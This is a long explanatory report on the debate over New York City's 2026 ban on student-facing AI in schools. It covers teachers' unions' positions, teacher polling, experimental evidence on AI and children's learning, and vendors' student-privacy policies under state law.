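Much of the petition raised concerns that any parent might share, but the teachers added arguments about their own work. In the coalition's March statement, Meijer, speaking for MORE, called AI in schools "a labor issue" and wrote, "Educators face an unsustainable workload, and AI is not the solution to this problem."

Meijer did not spell out the argument, but it is easy to reconstruct. Teachers are short of time because they have too many pupils and too much paperwork. If a school responds with a program that drafts lessons and comments on essays, classes stay the same size and teachers must also check the program's output. The petition's suggestion that the city spend software money on smaller classes follows the same reasoning.

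Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled 545 teachers across the country for National Public Radio (NPR) between April 27 and May 5. Of the teachers who had used AI in their work, 69 percent said it had made them more productive, and 2 percent said it had made them less productive. But 43 percent of them reported saving less than an hour a week or no time at all, while 22 percent reported saving three hours or more. Since about six in ten teachers had used AI, only around one in seven of all teachers saved that much. Meijer was therefore right that AI had not solved the workload problem for most teachers, though most of those who used it found it helpful.

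Her second worry was "the deskilling and deprofessionalization of teaching". A teacher who plans lessons and reads drafts learns how children misunderstand things, and may lose that skill if software takes over planning and feedback. A district may then decide that less experienced people can do the job. Meijer returned to this in July, writing that schools were pushing teachers to adopt programs that give pupils instant feedback on writing. She also warned that the companies could raise their prices once schools depended on tools that are free for now.

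Teachers nationally did not generally share the fear for their jobs. In the Ipsos poll, 68 percent disagreed that AI will eventually reduce the need for teachers, and 20 percent agreed. But 52 percent also disagreed that AI was making them better teachers, while 32 percent agreed.

Anskat made the remaining argument, which was about blame. When an approved tool goes wrong, she wrote, "the burden falls on school based staff". An episode in August gave her some support. The AI company Anthropic had launched a version of its chatbot for teachers with promises about privacy, then clarified that teachers who upload pupils' work might still break federal privacy law without further approval from the district, according to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026). Few teachers would know that without being told. The coalition's teachers and their union's leaders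 came closest to agreeing on this argument.

### MORE and the union leadership

The Movement of Rank and File Educators (MORE) is a caucus within the UFT, roughly like a party in a legislature. It runs against the Unity caucus, which includes the union's president, Michael Mulgrew, and dominates the assembly of school delegates. MORE's members can speak as union members, as Anskat and Monaco did, but they do not set the union's policy. News reports that "teachers" wanted a moratorium were therefore not evidence that the union did.

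In the spring, the UFT was teaching its members to use AI. More than 1,100 members attended its May 16 conference at a Midtown hotel, where workshops covered Microsoft's chatbot Copilot and lesson planning with ChatGPT, according to UFT's *Keepers of the dream* (2026). One session was billed as a way to relieve teachers' Sunday-evening dread of a week of unplanned lessons. Samuels attended as a guest.

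Mulgrew addressed the idea of a ban at the union's delegate assembly on June 10. The only detailed account of his remarks on AI is in *UFT Delegate Assembly* by Goldstein, a retired teacher and fierce critic of Mulgrew. Goldstein's unedited notes include the line "Some want it banned—unrealistic." According to the notes, Mulgrew wanted more guardrails for children and for privacy, wanted to train teachers to get what they needed from AI, and said the union had stopped administrators from using AI to observe and rate teachers. The official report, UFT's *Union eyes ‘voucher’ fight*, confirms the date but does not mention AI.

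According to Goldstein's notes, Mulgrew said that the union was training teachers to use AI to write IEPs for pupils with disabilities, a use of AI that the DOE had forbidden in March. Notes typed during a meeting can easily contain mistakes, and Mulgrew may have meant only part of the job. If the notes are accurate, the UFT was more enthusiastic about AI than the department that the campaigners were protesting against.

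By September he supported a ban, though a narrower one than the one he had called unrealistic. When the city announced its new rules, he welcomed the limits on screens but said in a UFT statement that the AI policy "leaves many questions unanswered". Much as Anskat had in March, he said the DOE should demand safeguards from companies before buying their products, instead of leaving "individual educators to figure out after the fact" whether a product was allowed. A week later he told Sparks that he supported the one-year ban on pupils' use of AI, and proposed that teachers trained in AI examine the products before anyone considered lifting it.

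It would be unfair to call this a simple reversal, because the September policy still allowed teachers to plan lessons with AI, which the union had been encouraging. But none of Mulgrew's spring remarks supported the petition, and the campaigners had to make their case without him.

### What the state and national unions wanted

The UFT belongs to the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a national union with about 1.8 million members. On May 27, AFT president Randi Weingarten proposed banning all student-facing AI in elementary school, including digital tutors, and letting older pupils use AI only under a teacher's supervision. She would also ban companion chatbots, which act as a friend or confidant, for children under 16, and most screen use before third grade. "I am not calling for a ban on AI or a bonfire of Chromebooks," she said (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big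 Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). In July, delegates to the AFT's convention voted to advocate for the plan's steps and for protections against AI in teachers' contracts (Sparks, 2026, *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*).

Within a couple of weeks of Weingarten's speech, the 82-member board of New York State United Teachers (NYSUT), the AFT's state affiliate, passed a resolution against student-facing AI through second grade. From third through eighth grade, the board would ban only AI that is not educational. A third grader could therefore keep using Amira under the state union's rules, but not under the national union's. *NYSUT calls for limits on screen time, student-facing AI in schools*, in the Yonkers Times, sets out each clause of the resolution.

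| | Through grade 2 | Grades 3 to 5 | Grades 6 to 8 | High school | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | No student-facing AI | No student-facing AI | No student-facing AI | No student-facing AI | Two years |
| AFT plan, May | No student-facing AI | No student-facing AI | With a teacher supervising | With a teacher supervising | No end date |
| NYSUT resolution, June | No student-facing AI | Educational AI only, supervised | Educational AI only, supervised | Supervised | No end date |

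For the youngest children, the unions asked for more than the coalition did, because they proposed lasting rules rather than a pause. They asked for much less for teenagers. They also described the dispute differently. NYSUT's president, Melinda Person, said that "educators are not anti-technology" and that the debate was about who decides how schools use technology, not whether it belongs there. The DOE had said much the same about AI in March, and the coalition had rejected that view.

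K-12 Dive's *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft* (2026) reported that Weingarten supported the temporary bans in New York and Los Angeles once the cities announced them. An AFT press release quoted her as saying that New York had adopted "our framework". The city's ban resembled her plan in the elementary grades, but it runs through eighth grade, further than she had proposed, and the petition had been circulating for five months before her speech.

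### The union's academy and its agreement with Microsoft

Unlike the coalition, the AFT has a financial tie to the AI industry. In July 2025 it joined Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in setting up the National Academy for AI Instruction, a five-year, $23 million project that aims to train 400,000 teachers by 2030. The academy holds workshops at the UFT's headquarters in Manhattan.

UFT's *Harnessing AI to support educators* suggests that the sessions are more than sales pitches. Each one starts with the AFT's list of nine principles for protecting teachers and pupils. Natalia Babushkina, who teaches math and English as a new language at a Brooklyn high school, attended the first in-person workshop. She uses AI to adapt algebra lessons for pupils who are learning English, but warned that pupils who use it badly may learn nothing. Brian Cheng, a school librarian in Queens, teaches children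 to spot faked videos and wants them to think about the energy it takes to make one.

Union leaders who take the companies' money to train teachers might hesitate to criticize the products. Weingarten said the companies had kept their promise to stay out of the training curriculum. Her May plan is better evidence of independence than her assurance, because it asked schools to keep a category of the industry's products out of elementary classrooms. But the sponsors could accept that more easily than a company like Amira could, since much of what they sell to schools is for teachers and older pupils.

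On September 9, a week after the city's ban, Weingarten and Mulgrew announced an agreement with Microsoft. Its text, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *National AI Safety & Privacy Standard* (2026), bars Microsoft from using pupils' or teachers' data to train AI models, except for safety and security, and from selling the data or using it for advertising. The school controls how long Microsoft keeps the data. The standard also forbids companion chatbots and requires Microsoft to report a data breach within 72 hours, according to Sparks. Districts can add these terms to their contracts from November 1, and Fortune (2026) noted that the terms become legally enforceable only when a district does so.

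The agreement is stronger than a voluntary pledge, but it would have changed little of what led to the protest. It binds only Microsoft, and the products that parents complained about most, Amira and Gemini, belong to other companies. It also excludes general-purpose office software used in schools. That appears to exclude the chatbots in the DOE's Microsoft 365 programs, which had worried Hasan.

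Josh Golin, who directs Fairplay, a national group that opposes marketing to children, praised the agreement's privacy terms but said it "elides the most important question of all", which is whether pupils should use AI products in school. In *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (Verghese, 2026), he also objected that schools would have to enforce the contract themselves, and called for a five-year pause. His criticism of the agreement is fair, but it is less fair to the unions, whose leaders had taken a position on AI use by young children in the spring and were by then supporting the city's ban.

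### What teachers told the pollsters

The NPR/Ipsos poll is the best evidence of whether ordinary teachers shared the coalition's concerns, and many did share its concern about pupils' thinking. Ipsos asked teachers how well certain statements about pupils' use of AI for schoolwork matched their own views. Fifty-four percent answered "extremely well" or "very well" for the statement that AI makes it harder to learn critical thinking, and 55 percent did so for the statement that it is mostly a shortcut for avoiding work. Sixty-five percent agreed that AI is hurting pupils' ability to form real relationships.

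Samuels hoped that AI would help children who had fallen behind. The poll asked teachers how well the statement that AI helps such pupils catch up described their views. Only 3 percent answered extremely or very well, and 61 percent answered not too well or not at all. This may be the poll's most awkward finding for the DOE. But it measures opinion, and 56 percent of the teachers reported that their pupils did not use AI in class on any day of a typical week, so many were judging tools they had not seen in use.

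The teachers were more divided on AI's overall effect on education. Forty percent thought it was negative, 9 percent positive and 49 percent mixed. Seventy-eight percent agreed that schools should teach pupils to use AI responsibly. A school can teach some of that without giving pupils a chatbot, as Cheng does with his faked videos. But many of those teachers probably had supervised practice in mind, which the petition would have stopped for two years, even in high school.

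Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history at a Manhattan high school, holds both views. She warns her students that they will never develop critical thinking if they rely on AI for it, but she agreed with Weingarten's approach and told Sparks, "We need to teach kids how to use it." A pollster could count her among the worried teachers, though she might not have signed the petition.

Ipsos did not ask teachers about a ban or a moratorium of any length. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* reported the poll's figures alongside the announcement of the New York and Los Angeles bans, and a reader could easily have taken them as support for the bans. Ipsos also did not ask about pupils' data or the climate, two of the coalition's main arguments. Its questions did not distinguish a school-provided reading tutor from a chatbot on a pupil's phone, although a school ban affects the first and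 barely affects the second. Ipsos did not publish separate results for New York City, and a national sample of 545 would include perhaps a dozen of the city's teachers.

The coalition had good grounds for saying that teachers were worried about what AI does to pupils, but much weaker grounds for saying that the city's teachers wanted a two-year halt, since no pollster appears to have asked them. The national figures also complicate the choice of which grades to protect first. The unions' proposals and the city's ban were strictest for the youngest children, but Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026) reports that 32 percent of elementary teachers thought AI's effect on education was negative, compared with 47 percent of high school teachers.

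## Does using AI harm children's learning?

Many teachers believe AI makes it harder for pupils to learn critical thinking, but a poll cannot show whether they are right. The campaigners said research supported them. In the coalition's March statement, which the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy published, they cited "growing evidence" that using AI in the classroom undermines children's cognitive development. In July MORE-UFT made a separate claim: "There are no peer reviewed scientific studies that prove the efficacy of AI."

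One claim is that AI harms children's learning. A second, weaker claim is that nobody has shown it helps, which would also be true if it made no difference. Mamdani made a version of the second claim when he announced the ban, saying he had "yet to see a study" showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school pupils, leaving aside research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (transcript in NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). In March, Clancy had complained that the DOE's guidance asserted, with no research behind it, that AI could improve learning and prevent cognitive offloading.

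### How a pupil can get the answer and miss the lesson

Suppose a seventh grader has this homework problem: a jacket costs $60 after a 25 percent discount, so what did it cost before? Many children add 25 percent of $60 and get $75. To get it right, the child has to see that the store took 25 percent off the old price, not the new one. That makes $60 three-quarters of the old price, which was $80. The teacher set the problem so that children would notice which price the discount applies to.

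A child who types the problem into a chatbot and copies down "$80" has correct homework but still does not know what the 25 percent is a percentage of. On Friday's test, the child sees a pair of shoes at 40 percent off and adds 40 percent.

Letting a tool do some of the thinking is called cognitive offloading, and whether it harms learning depends on which step the tool takes over. Suppose a child has to find the original price of an item that costs $60 after a 25 percent discount. If she sees that she needs to divide 60 by 0.75 and does the division on a calculator, she has offloaded only arithmetic that the lesson was not about. A chatbot that replied "25 percent of which price?" would also leave the hard step to her.

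Children have good reasons to let AI do work they should do themselves. *AI's future for students is in our hands*, a report by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, points out that AI is easy to use and improves grades for little effort, and that much of school consists of completing assignments for grades. It adds that young learners are especially likely to accept AI's mistakes as fact, because they lack the basic knowledge to spot them. Rebecca Winthrop, a senior fellow at Brookings, said in Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) that when AI "tells them what the answer is", children "are not thinking for themselves".

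### The report that both sides quoted

Winthrop co-wrote the study that came up most often in the New York dispute, the Brookings Institution's *A new direction for students in an AI world*. The DOE and Clancy both quoted it in March. Twenty-nine City Council members quoted its main conclusion in a June letter asking for a pause (posted by Class Size Matters, 2026).

Brookings called the study a "premortem", meaning that its researchers tried to identify in advance what could go wrong. Over about a year, they consulted more than 500 students, teachers, parents, education leaders and technologists in 50 countries and reviewed more than 400 studies. They also ran a Delphi panel, in which experts typically answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' responses. They concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow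 its benefits", mainly because the risks affect a child's basic ability to learn, which the child needs to enjoy the benefits.

A study like this is good at identifying what might go wrong and why, but it cannot measure how often those problems occur or how much learning a child loses. Many of the people interviewed described what they had seen or feared, and the researchers had set out to look for risks. William Penuel, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, found the report useful for anticipating harms but objected that it does not systematically weigh evidence by its quality or type, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026). This is a serious weakness because the report's best-known sentence weighs risks against benefits. Burns, Winthrop and colleagues wrote in *A New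 Direction for Students in an AI World*, their slides about the study, that they had not meant the study to be the definitive word.

The coalition quoted Brookings accurately, but none of the report's 12 recommendations is a moratorium. One is to use "AI tools that teach, not tell", which is closer to the DOE's position than to the coalition's. Brookings also counted risks from children's unsupervised use of AI outside school, which a school moratorium does not stop. A member of the study's steering committee said, "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are."

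### Better practice, worse exams

Experiments can measure AI's effect on learning, which the Brookings study could not. Researchers randomly choose which pupils get AI and later test everyone without it. The best-known experiment of this kind in schools took place in Turkey and is reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. The researchers divided nearly a thousand high school math students into three groups. One group practiced with a plain GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ChatGPT, another with a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and the third without AI.

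During practice, students who used the plain chatbot earned grades 48 percent higher than students without AI, and those who used the tutor version earned grades 127 percent higher. On a later exam that everyone took without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor version scored about the same as the students who had never had AI.

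For every 10 points that students without AI earned in practice, students with the plain chatbot earned almost 15. On the exam, which they took without the chatbot, they earned a little over 8 points for every 10 earned by students who had practiced without AI. The practice grades measured what students could do with the chatbot's help, so a teacher who saw only those grades would have thought the chatbot was working well.

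The exam loss was smaller than "17 percent" may suggest. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put it at 0.19 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and researchers use it to compare results from different tests. A loss of 0.19 would move a student in the middle of a group of 100 down about eight places. On the Turkish exam, the loss was about 5 points out of 100. If 5 points were 17 percent of the usual score, students without AI averaged about 31 and those with the plain chatbot about 26.

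Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, worried that people who use AI as "a crutch" will not build the basic skills they need to use it well, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The experiment supports that worry about a chatbot that gives answers. The result is also disappointing for tutoring software, because students with the tutor version more than doubled their practice grades but apparently learned no more than students who worked without it.

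A current chatbot would make fewer mistakes in algebra than GPT-4, but it would also be better at doing students' homework. It isn't obvious which would matter more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools studies of university students, found no reliable difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, but the models of 2026 are much more capable than either.

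### Writing essays with ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), the study that got the most press attention, is weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 adults as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no help. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and most could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written.

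That last finding fits the idea of offloading well. But critics pointed out that the sample was small, and only 18 people returned for the final session. Weaker brain connectivity may mean someone is learning less, or only that the task is easier. None of the participants was a child, so the study could not show that AI undermines children's cognitive development.

Contractor and Reyes tested what students had learned from a similar task. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the rooms could use AI. Students with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards, in which AI was banned for everyone. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some students broke the rules on the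 first test, which may account for about a fifth of the immediate gain.

How students used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Most asked it to explain things, and they kept most of their advantage on the later test. The few who had it do the work for them handed in much better essays on the first day. When they wrote without help a week later, they did no better than students who had never had AI. This group was probably fewer than ten people. They had also chosen how to use the chatbot, so they may have been less interested from the start, but the pattern is the same as in Turkey.

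In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial, with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university. They compared sections of the same course and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. It also cut students' activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations, a very large drop. Grades fell more among students who were the first in their families to attend college.

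One likely reason for the difference is study time. The students at Middlebury were supervised, and nearly all of them worked for the full 35 minutes. In an ordinary course, a student who gets help quickly can stop early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students did equally well on the exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which uses records from the math practice platform ALEKS, also links AI to shorter study time and less knowledge. Four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and has a commercial interest in students practicing there instead of asking a chatbot.

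So AI may help students learn more per hour but also tempt them to study for fewer hours. Teachers can control how long students study during a lesson but have much less control over homework.

### The trials that found gains

MORE's claim that no peer-reviewed study proves AI's efficacy is wrong if it covers students of all ages. Medical journals have published randomized trials in which medical and dental students learned more with ChatGPT than with ordinary study materials. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 trials, leaving out their own, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests that students took without AI. That is respectable for education, where the typical gain across 747 trials of programs of all kinds was 0.10.

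But nine of the 14 trials were with university students. The table gives results for the other five.

| Pupils | How they used AI | Effect on later tests without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 839 high school students in Turkey, math | Plain chatbot | −0.19 |
| The same trial | Tutor version with hints | −0.01 |
| 349 tenth graders in China, physics | AI feedback on homework or help on request | +0.03 to +0.21, none statistically clear |
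| 759 secondary students in Nigeria, English | Chatbot sessions with a teacher | +0.24 in English skills; +0.21 on the school exam |
| 1,423 seventh and eighth graders in Sierra Leone, math | Gemini in half of the week's lessons | +0.26 |
| 69 beginner programmers aged 10 to 17 | AI that writes code | −0.05 at once; +0.41 a week later, only marginal |

The young programmers showed a gap between practice and exams like the one found in Turkey. Children who used the AI did 1.67 standard deviations better during training than children who learned without it, but no better on the test right afterwards.

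Supporters of AI in schools most often cite the World Bank's trial in Nigeria, where students practiced English with Microsoft's Copilot in teacher-guided after-school classes. The students did better on both the researchers' test and the school's regular exam, so they had learned more than how to answer the researchers' questions. But some of the gain may have come from the extra English classes rather than from Copilot.

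Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which Google and a partner, Fab AI, tested Google's own product. The researchers randomly assigned 48 math classrooms and asked teachers in some of them to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which takes pupils through a problem in steps, for 12 hours over eight weeks.

This is the kind of research Mamdani said he was leaving aside. He had reason to be wary, because companies are more likely to publish successes than failures. But Google's team registered its plan before the trial, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards, and a randomized comparison still has value when its sponsor has an interest in the result. A better reason for doubt is that Sierra Leone's schools are very different from New York's. Brookings sees the greatest promise for AI where teachers are scarce, and a chatbot that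 improves on the teaching available there might not improve on a lesson in New York.

### What is known about children under 14

The ban covers children from age two to about 14. For most of 2026 there was almost no good research on American children of that age. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* and found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. None of the 20 tested AI on pupils in American schools. So when the coalition spoke of growing evidence in March, neither it nor the DOE had a strong experiment on children like those in New York's classrooms.

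The number of studies was growing quickly. Stanford SCALE's November update, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counted 52 strong studies, including five new ones of pupils using AI in American schools. It warned against generalizing from these to schools across the country.

The most useful trial for judging New York's policy came out in August, a few weeks before the ban. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The pupils were already getting daily remedial math sessions, during which a randomly chosen group used Khan Academy, an online practice program, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The researchers had set up Khanmigo to coach pupils rather than give them answers.

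Pupils in that group gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This is a small gain, similar to what other pupils get from Khan Academy without AI, probably because pupils mostly ignored the tutor. Nearly all tried it, but the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days. Pupils wrote to it in only 17 percent of the sessions where they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. Many of the messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested question.

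The trial did find a benefit in middle schools, so Mamdani's statement was out of date if he meant any benefit at all. But he could fairly reply that the benefit probably came from the math practice. The trial is equally awkward for the coalition, because two years with an AI tutor did not lower these children's math scores. However, it did not measure creativity or critical thinking, and the children rarely used the tutor, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of heavy use.

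Other evidence on middle schoolers is more limited. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports a study that found tentative signs of better math skills among struggling middle schoolers who did a little AI-powered practice. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, in which Google's LearnLM model drafted messages to pupils and human tutors checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved the great majority without changes, which suggests the drafts were sound, but the researchers said that measuring lasting effects on learning would require a different kind of study.

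There is hardly any evidence on elementary school children. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* mentions one study in which a ChatGPT-based system improved primary pupils' work on word problems, and calls it promising but not enough to generalize from. The same article argues that younger children are probably less likely to question a chatbot's answers because they are still learning to judge their own understanding. This is plausible, but the article does not measure it. None of the trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled included a child under ten.

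### Does Amira work?

Many of the children whose parents objected to Amira were younger than that. None of the trials described so far tested a program that listens to children read, so their results do not show whether Amira helps or harms children's learning.

In LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Amira's chief executive, Mark Angel, said that independent teams had examined no other large-scale teaching program so often "with this consistency of positive impact". The quoted statement does not include effect sizes or identify the teams or their funders. The company also pointed to earlier research on AI tutoring. For that claim, the article links to a review of intelligent tutoring systems, an older type of software that adapts exercises to each pupil. Those systems have a fairly good record, particularly in math, but that does not show that Amira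 teaches first graders to read.

Susanna Loeb, who worked on both Stanford reviews and runs a Stanford center that studies tutoring, disagreed with him about the field as a whole. She told the same reporter that researchers had no solid evidence yet that AI tutoring works on a large scale in American schools. She said the biggest finding so far was that few children use the programs enough to benefit. That is what happened with Khanmigo in Tennessee. Low use would also make a study of the children who used Amira most misleading, since they may be the keenest readers.

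Wendy Graham, a New Mexico teacher whose two children were given Amira in a summer program, said her daughter stumbled over the word "usually" while using it. The program had her repeat the word and spend time on its meaning, although she already knew the meaning and had only failed to sound the word out. Graham's son refused to use the program at all. Two children in one family are little evidence about a product in 222 New York schools, but a program that misidentifies why a child is stuck will give the wrong help.

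The DOE could have measured Amira's effect on reading by comparing scores in schools that were about to start using it with scores in similar schools that were not, or by choosing at random which schools got it first. Parents who called their children guinea pigs might not have liked that idea, but with 222 schools, even a modest effect would probably have shown up.

### Tool design, teachers and age

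The evidence is clearest on how to design students' use of AI. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which students used the same AI tool, but researchers randomly chose some of them to be steered toward using it to learn and not just to get answers. The steering took the form of hints, written advice or a requirement to take notes. The steered students did better on later tests in four of the experiments, and steering made no difference in the other two.

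However, these experiments mostly show that an AI tutor is better than a chatbot that gives answers, not that it is better than no AI. In Turkey, students who used the tutor did better than those who used the plain chatbot, but only about as well as those who practiced without AI. A vendor that cites the comparison with the chatbot has not shown that a school should buy its product.

Some of the benefit may come from how software chooses practice problems rather than from the chatbot's conversation. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung et al., 2026) reports on 770 high school students in a Python programming course who all used the same AI tutor. For some of them, software also chose which practice problem came next. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, with no extra class time and no extra work for their teachers.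 Choosing the next problem is a narrow task that leaves the solving to the student, and it is close to what Waggle and other adaptive programs were already supposed to do.

It is harder to say how much a teacher's supervision helps. The clearest gains in schools came in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, where teachers led the sessions. But researchers there did not compare the same chatbot with and without a teacher, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the teacher. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) reports math gains from a chatbot called Rori in a trial in Ghana. Pupils used it on their own for two half-hour sessions a week, with teachers there mainly to fix technical problems. That trial covered only 11 schools, so a couple of unusually good ones could have skewed the result. In Tennessee, pupils had a scheduled session every day and still did not use the tutor.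 The evidence on time suggests that supervision probably helps most by keeping pupils working on problems they could otherwise hand to the chatbot.

Accelerate, an American nonprofit that funds research on tutoring, had commissioned independent tests of AI tools in ordinary classrooms during the 2025–26 school year. It promised in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) to publish a summary of every study, including those with disappointing results.

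Current evidence gives good support to the coalition's claim of harm when teenagers or college students can get answers from a chatbot and decide how long to work. It gives much less support to the claim for supervised lessons with a tool that withholds answers, and no strong experiment has tested the claim on children in the first years of school. MORE's claim is too broad, but it is close to true for the grades the city chose, because the best American trial in those grades found a small gain that may not have come from AI.

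The city was therefore strictest with younger children, for whom there is the least evidence. That can be sensible, because a six-year-old who loses a year of learning to read has lost more than a sixteen-year-old who does badly in one math unit, and knows less that would help catch a chatbot's mistakes. But it is a judgment made under uncertainty, which the experiments do not settle. The harm measured in those experiments would be most likely among New York's high school students doing homework on their own phones, whom the moratorium does not cover.

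## How strong are the privacy and environmental objections?

The coalition made several arguments about pupils' data and the climate that do not depend on whether AI helps children learn. Parents could object to a company recording their six-year-olds, for example, even if Amira turned out to teach reading well. The privacy arguments rest mostly on state law, so readers can check them against the law's text and the companies' own policies.

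### What the law requires of vendors

New York's student privacy law, Education Law 2-d, applies to any company that receives identifiable data from pupils' records under an agreement with a school or district. The law's text, published by the New York State Senate as *Unauthorized release of personally identifiable information*, bans anyone from selling the data or using it for marketing. A company may use the data only for the purposes in its contract. It must encrypt the data, limit which employees see it, and get a parent's written consent before passing it to anyone who is not helping to carry out the contract. After a leak, it must tell the district without unreasonable delay and pay for notifying families. The state's chief privacy officer can bar a company that releases data unlawfully from receiving pupils' data for up to five years.

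None of this is specific to AI. The provision that the campaigners relied on most is the definition of a "commercial or marketing purpose" in the New York State Education Department's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*. The definition includes using student data "to develop, improve or market products or services to students". A vendor may therefore use a child's data to teach that child, but not to build a better product for other children. This rule is awkward for AI companies, which often improve their models by training them on records of past use.

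In *Commercial and Marketing*, the state's chief privacy officer, DeCandia (2023), told districts that their contracts must forbid such uses. The memo also explains the law's main limit, which is that it protects only information from education records that could identify a pupil. A company that removes everything identifying from its data can argue that the law no longer applies. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT on a personal account is probably outside the law too, because nothing in the conversation comes from a school record.

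The DOE rewrote its own rule, Regulation A-820, in May 2025. The NYC Department of Education's *Confidentiality, Retention, and Disclosure of Student Records and Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) repeats the ban on using pupils' data to improve products and gives the department 60 days after discovering a breach to notify families. Vendors must return or destroy data they no longer need, and removing names does not count as destroying it.

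### Amira's changing privacy policy

In a statement that the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy published in March, Haimson charged that companies used pupils' information to improve some of the AI products in city schools, and that they admitted this in their privacy policies. This was still true of Amira in July. In its *Privacy Policy* (2026), dated July 20, Amira Learning wrote of children's voice recordings, "We also use these recordings to improve the AI models supporting our Services". This practice conflicts directly with the state's definition.

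The policy does not prove that Amira broke the law in New York. It covered the whole country, and Amira also signs separate data agreements with districts, which can forbid what the general policy allows. The company was also giving a milder account at the time. At the end of July, Amira Learning's *Trust Center* stated that the company improved its models only with anonymized features extracted from the recordings. An undated earlier document, Amira Learning's *Statement on the Security of Student Data*, describes training the models on a sample of recordings that the company chose to represent different accents, ages and reading levels and then anonymized.

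On August 4, Amira Learning rewrote its policy, stating that it "does not use voice recordings directly to train models" and trains them only on de-identified data. This is easier to reconcile with New York's law, though a strict reader could object that removing identifying details from a child's data to train a model is itself a use of the data to improve a product. The new policy also allows the company to de-identify a child's data instead of deleting it when a school stops using Amira. Regulation A-820 does not allow that, so a New York contract would have to override the policy.

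Haimson, one of the campaigners, reported that the privacy agreement for HMH's Writable links to a policy that allows the company to use data for "product improvement". She also objected to Google's Skills platform, which the principal of the city's proposed AI high school planned to use. According to her slides, Google restricts the platform to adults and may use people's data to send them promotions. If that is right, the school planned to put teenagers on a service that Google did not offer them, which would be a problem whether or not the service involved AI.

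Haimson also noted that MagicSchool's subcontractors include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is less serious, because the New York State Education Department binds subcontractors to the same duties as the vendor. Still, a teacher who picks one product may be sending data to several companies.

These examples support Haimson's charge about "some" products. The petition's broader claim was that "most AI-enabled programs" broke state law, which the campaigners did not show.

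### What happens to one child's voice

When a first grader starts using Amira, her school gives Amira Learning her full name, class, grade and preferred reading language. As she reads aloud into the headset, the program records her voice, which story she reads and where she taps. It encrypts the voice recording and sends it to the company's servers. In its guide for families, *Amira and Your Child's Privacy*, the company promises that recordings of American children stay in its "own secure facilities" in Ohio. According to its July and August policies, its servers are in Amazon's data centers, so "own" probably means space there that Amira controls.

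A student's teacher has access to her data, and Amira's employees and contractors may too if their jobs require it. A company that bought Amira could also receive the data, as long as it kept the same commitments. Amira promises not to sell the recordings or use them for advertising.

Under its July policy, Amira kept a child's recordings while the child was using the program under the school's license, then deleted or de-identified them, usually within weeks or a few months. By late November, its default was to save no practice audio and to delete assessment audio within 48 hours of scoring, according to Amira Learning's *Privacy & Security*. Districts can choose to keep recordings longer, up to the end of the school year.

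Amira has contradicted itself on whether it can still train its models on data from a district that keeps no recordings. In August it wrote that choosing no audio or short retention "precludes Amira from training models" with the district's data. In November it wrote that turning retention off "does not by itself decline model improvement", which has a separate setting. Amira may have changed the rule in between, but a parent comparing the two pages could not tell. Only the district can change either setting, and parents who want their child's recordings deleted have to go through the school.

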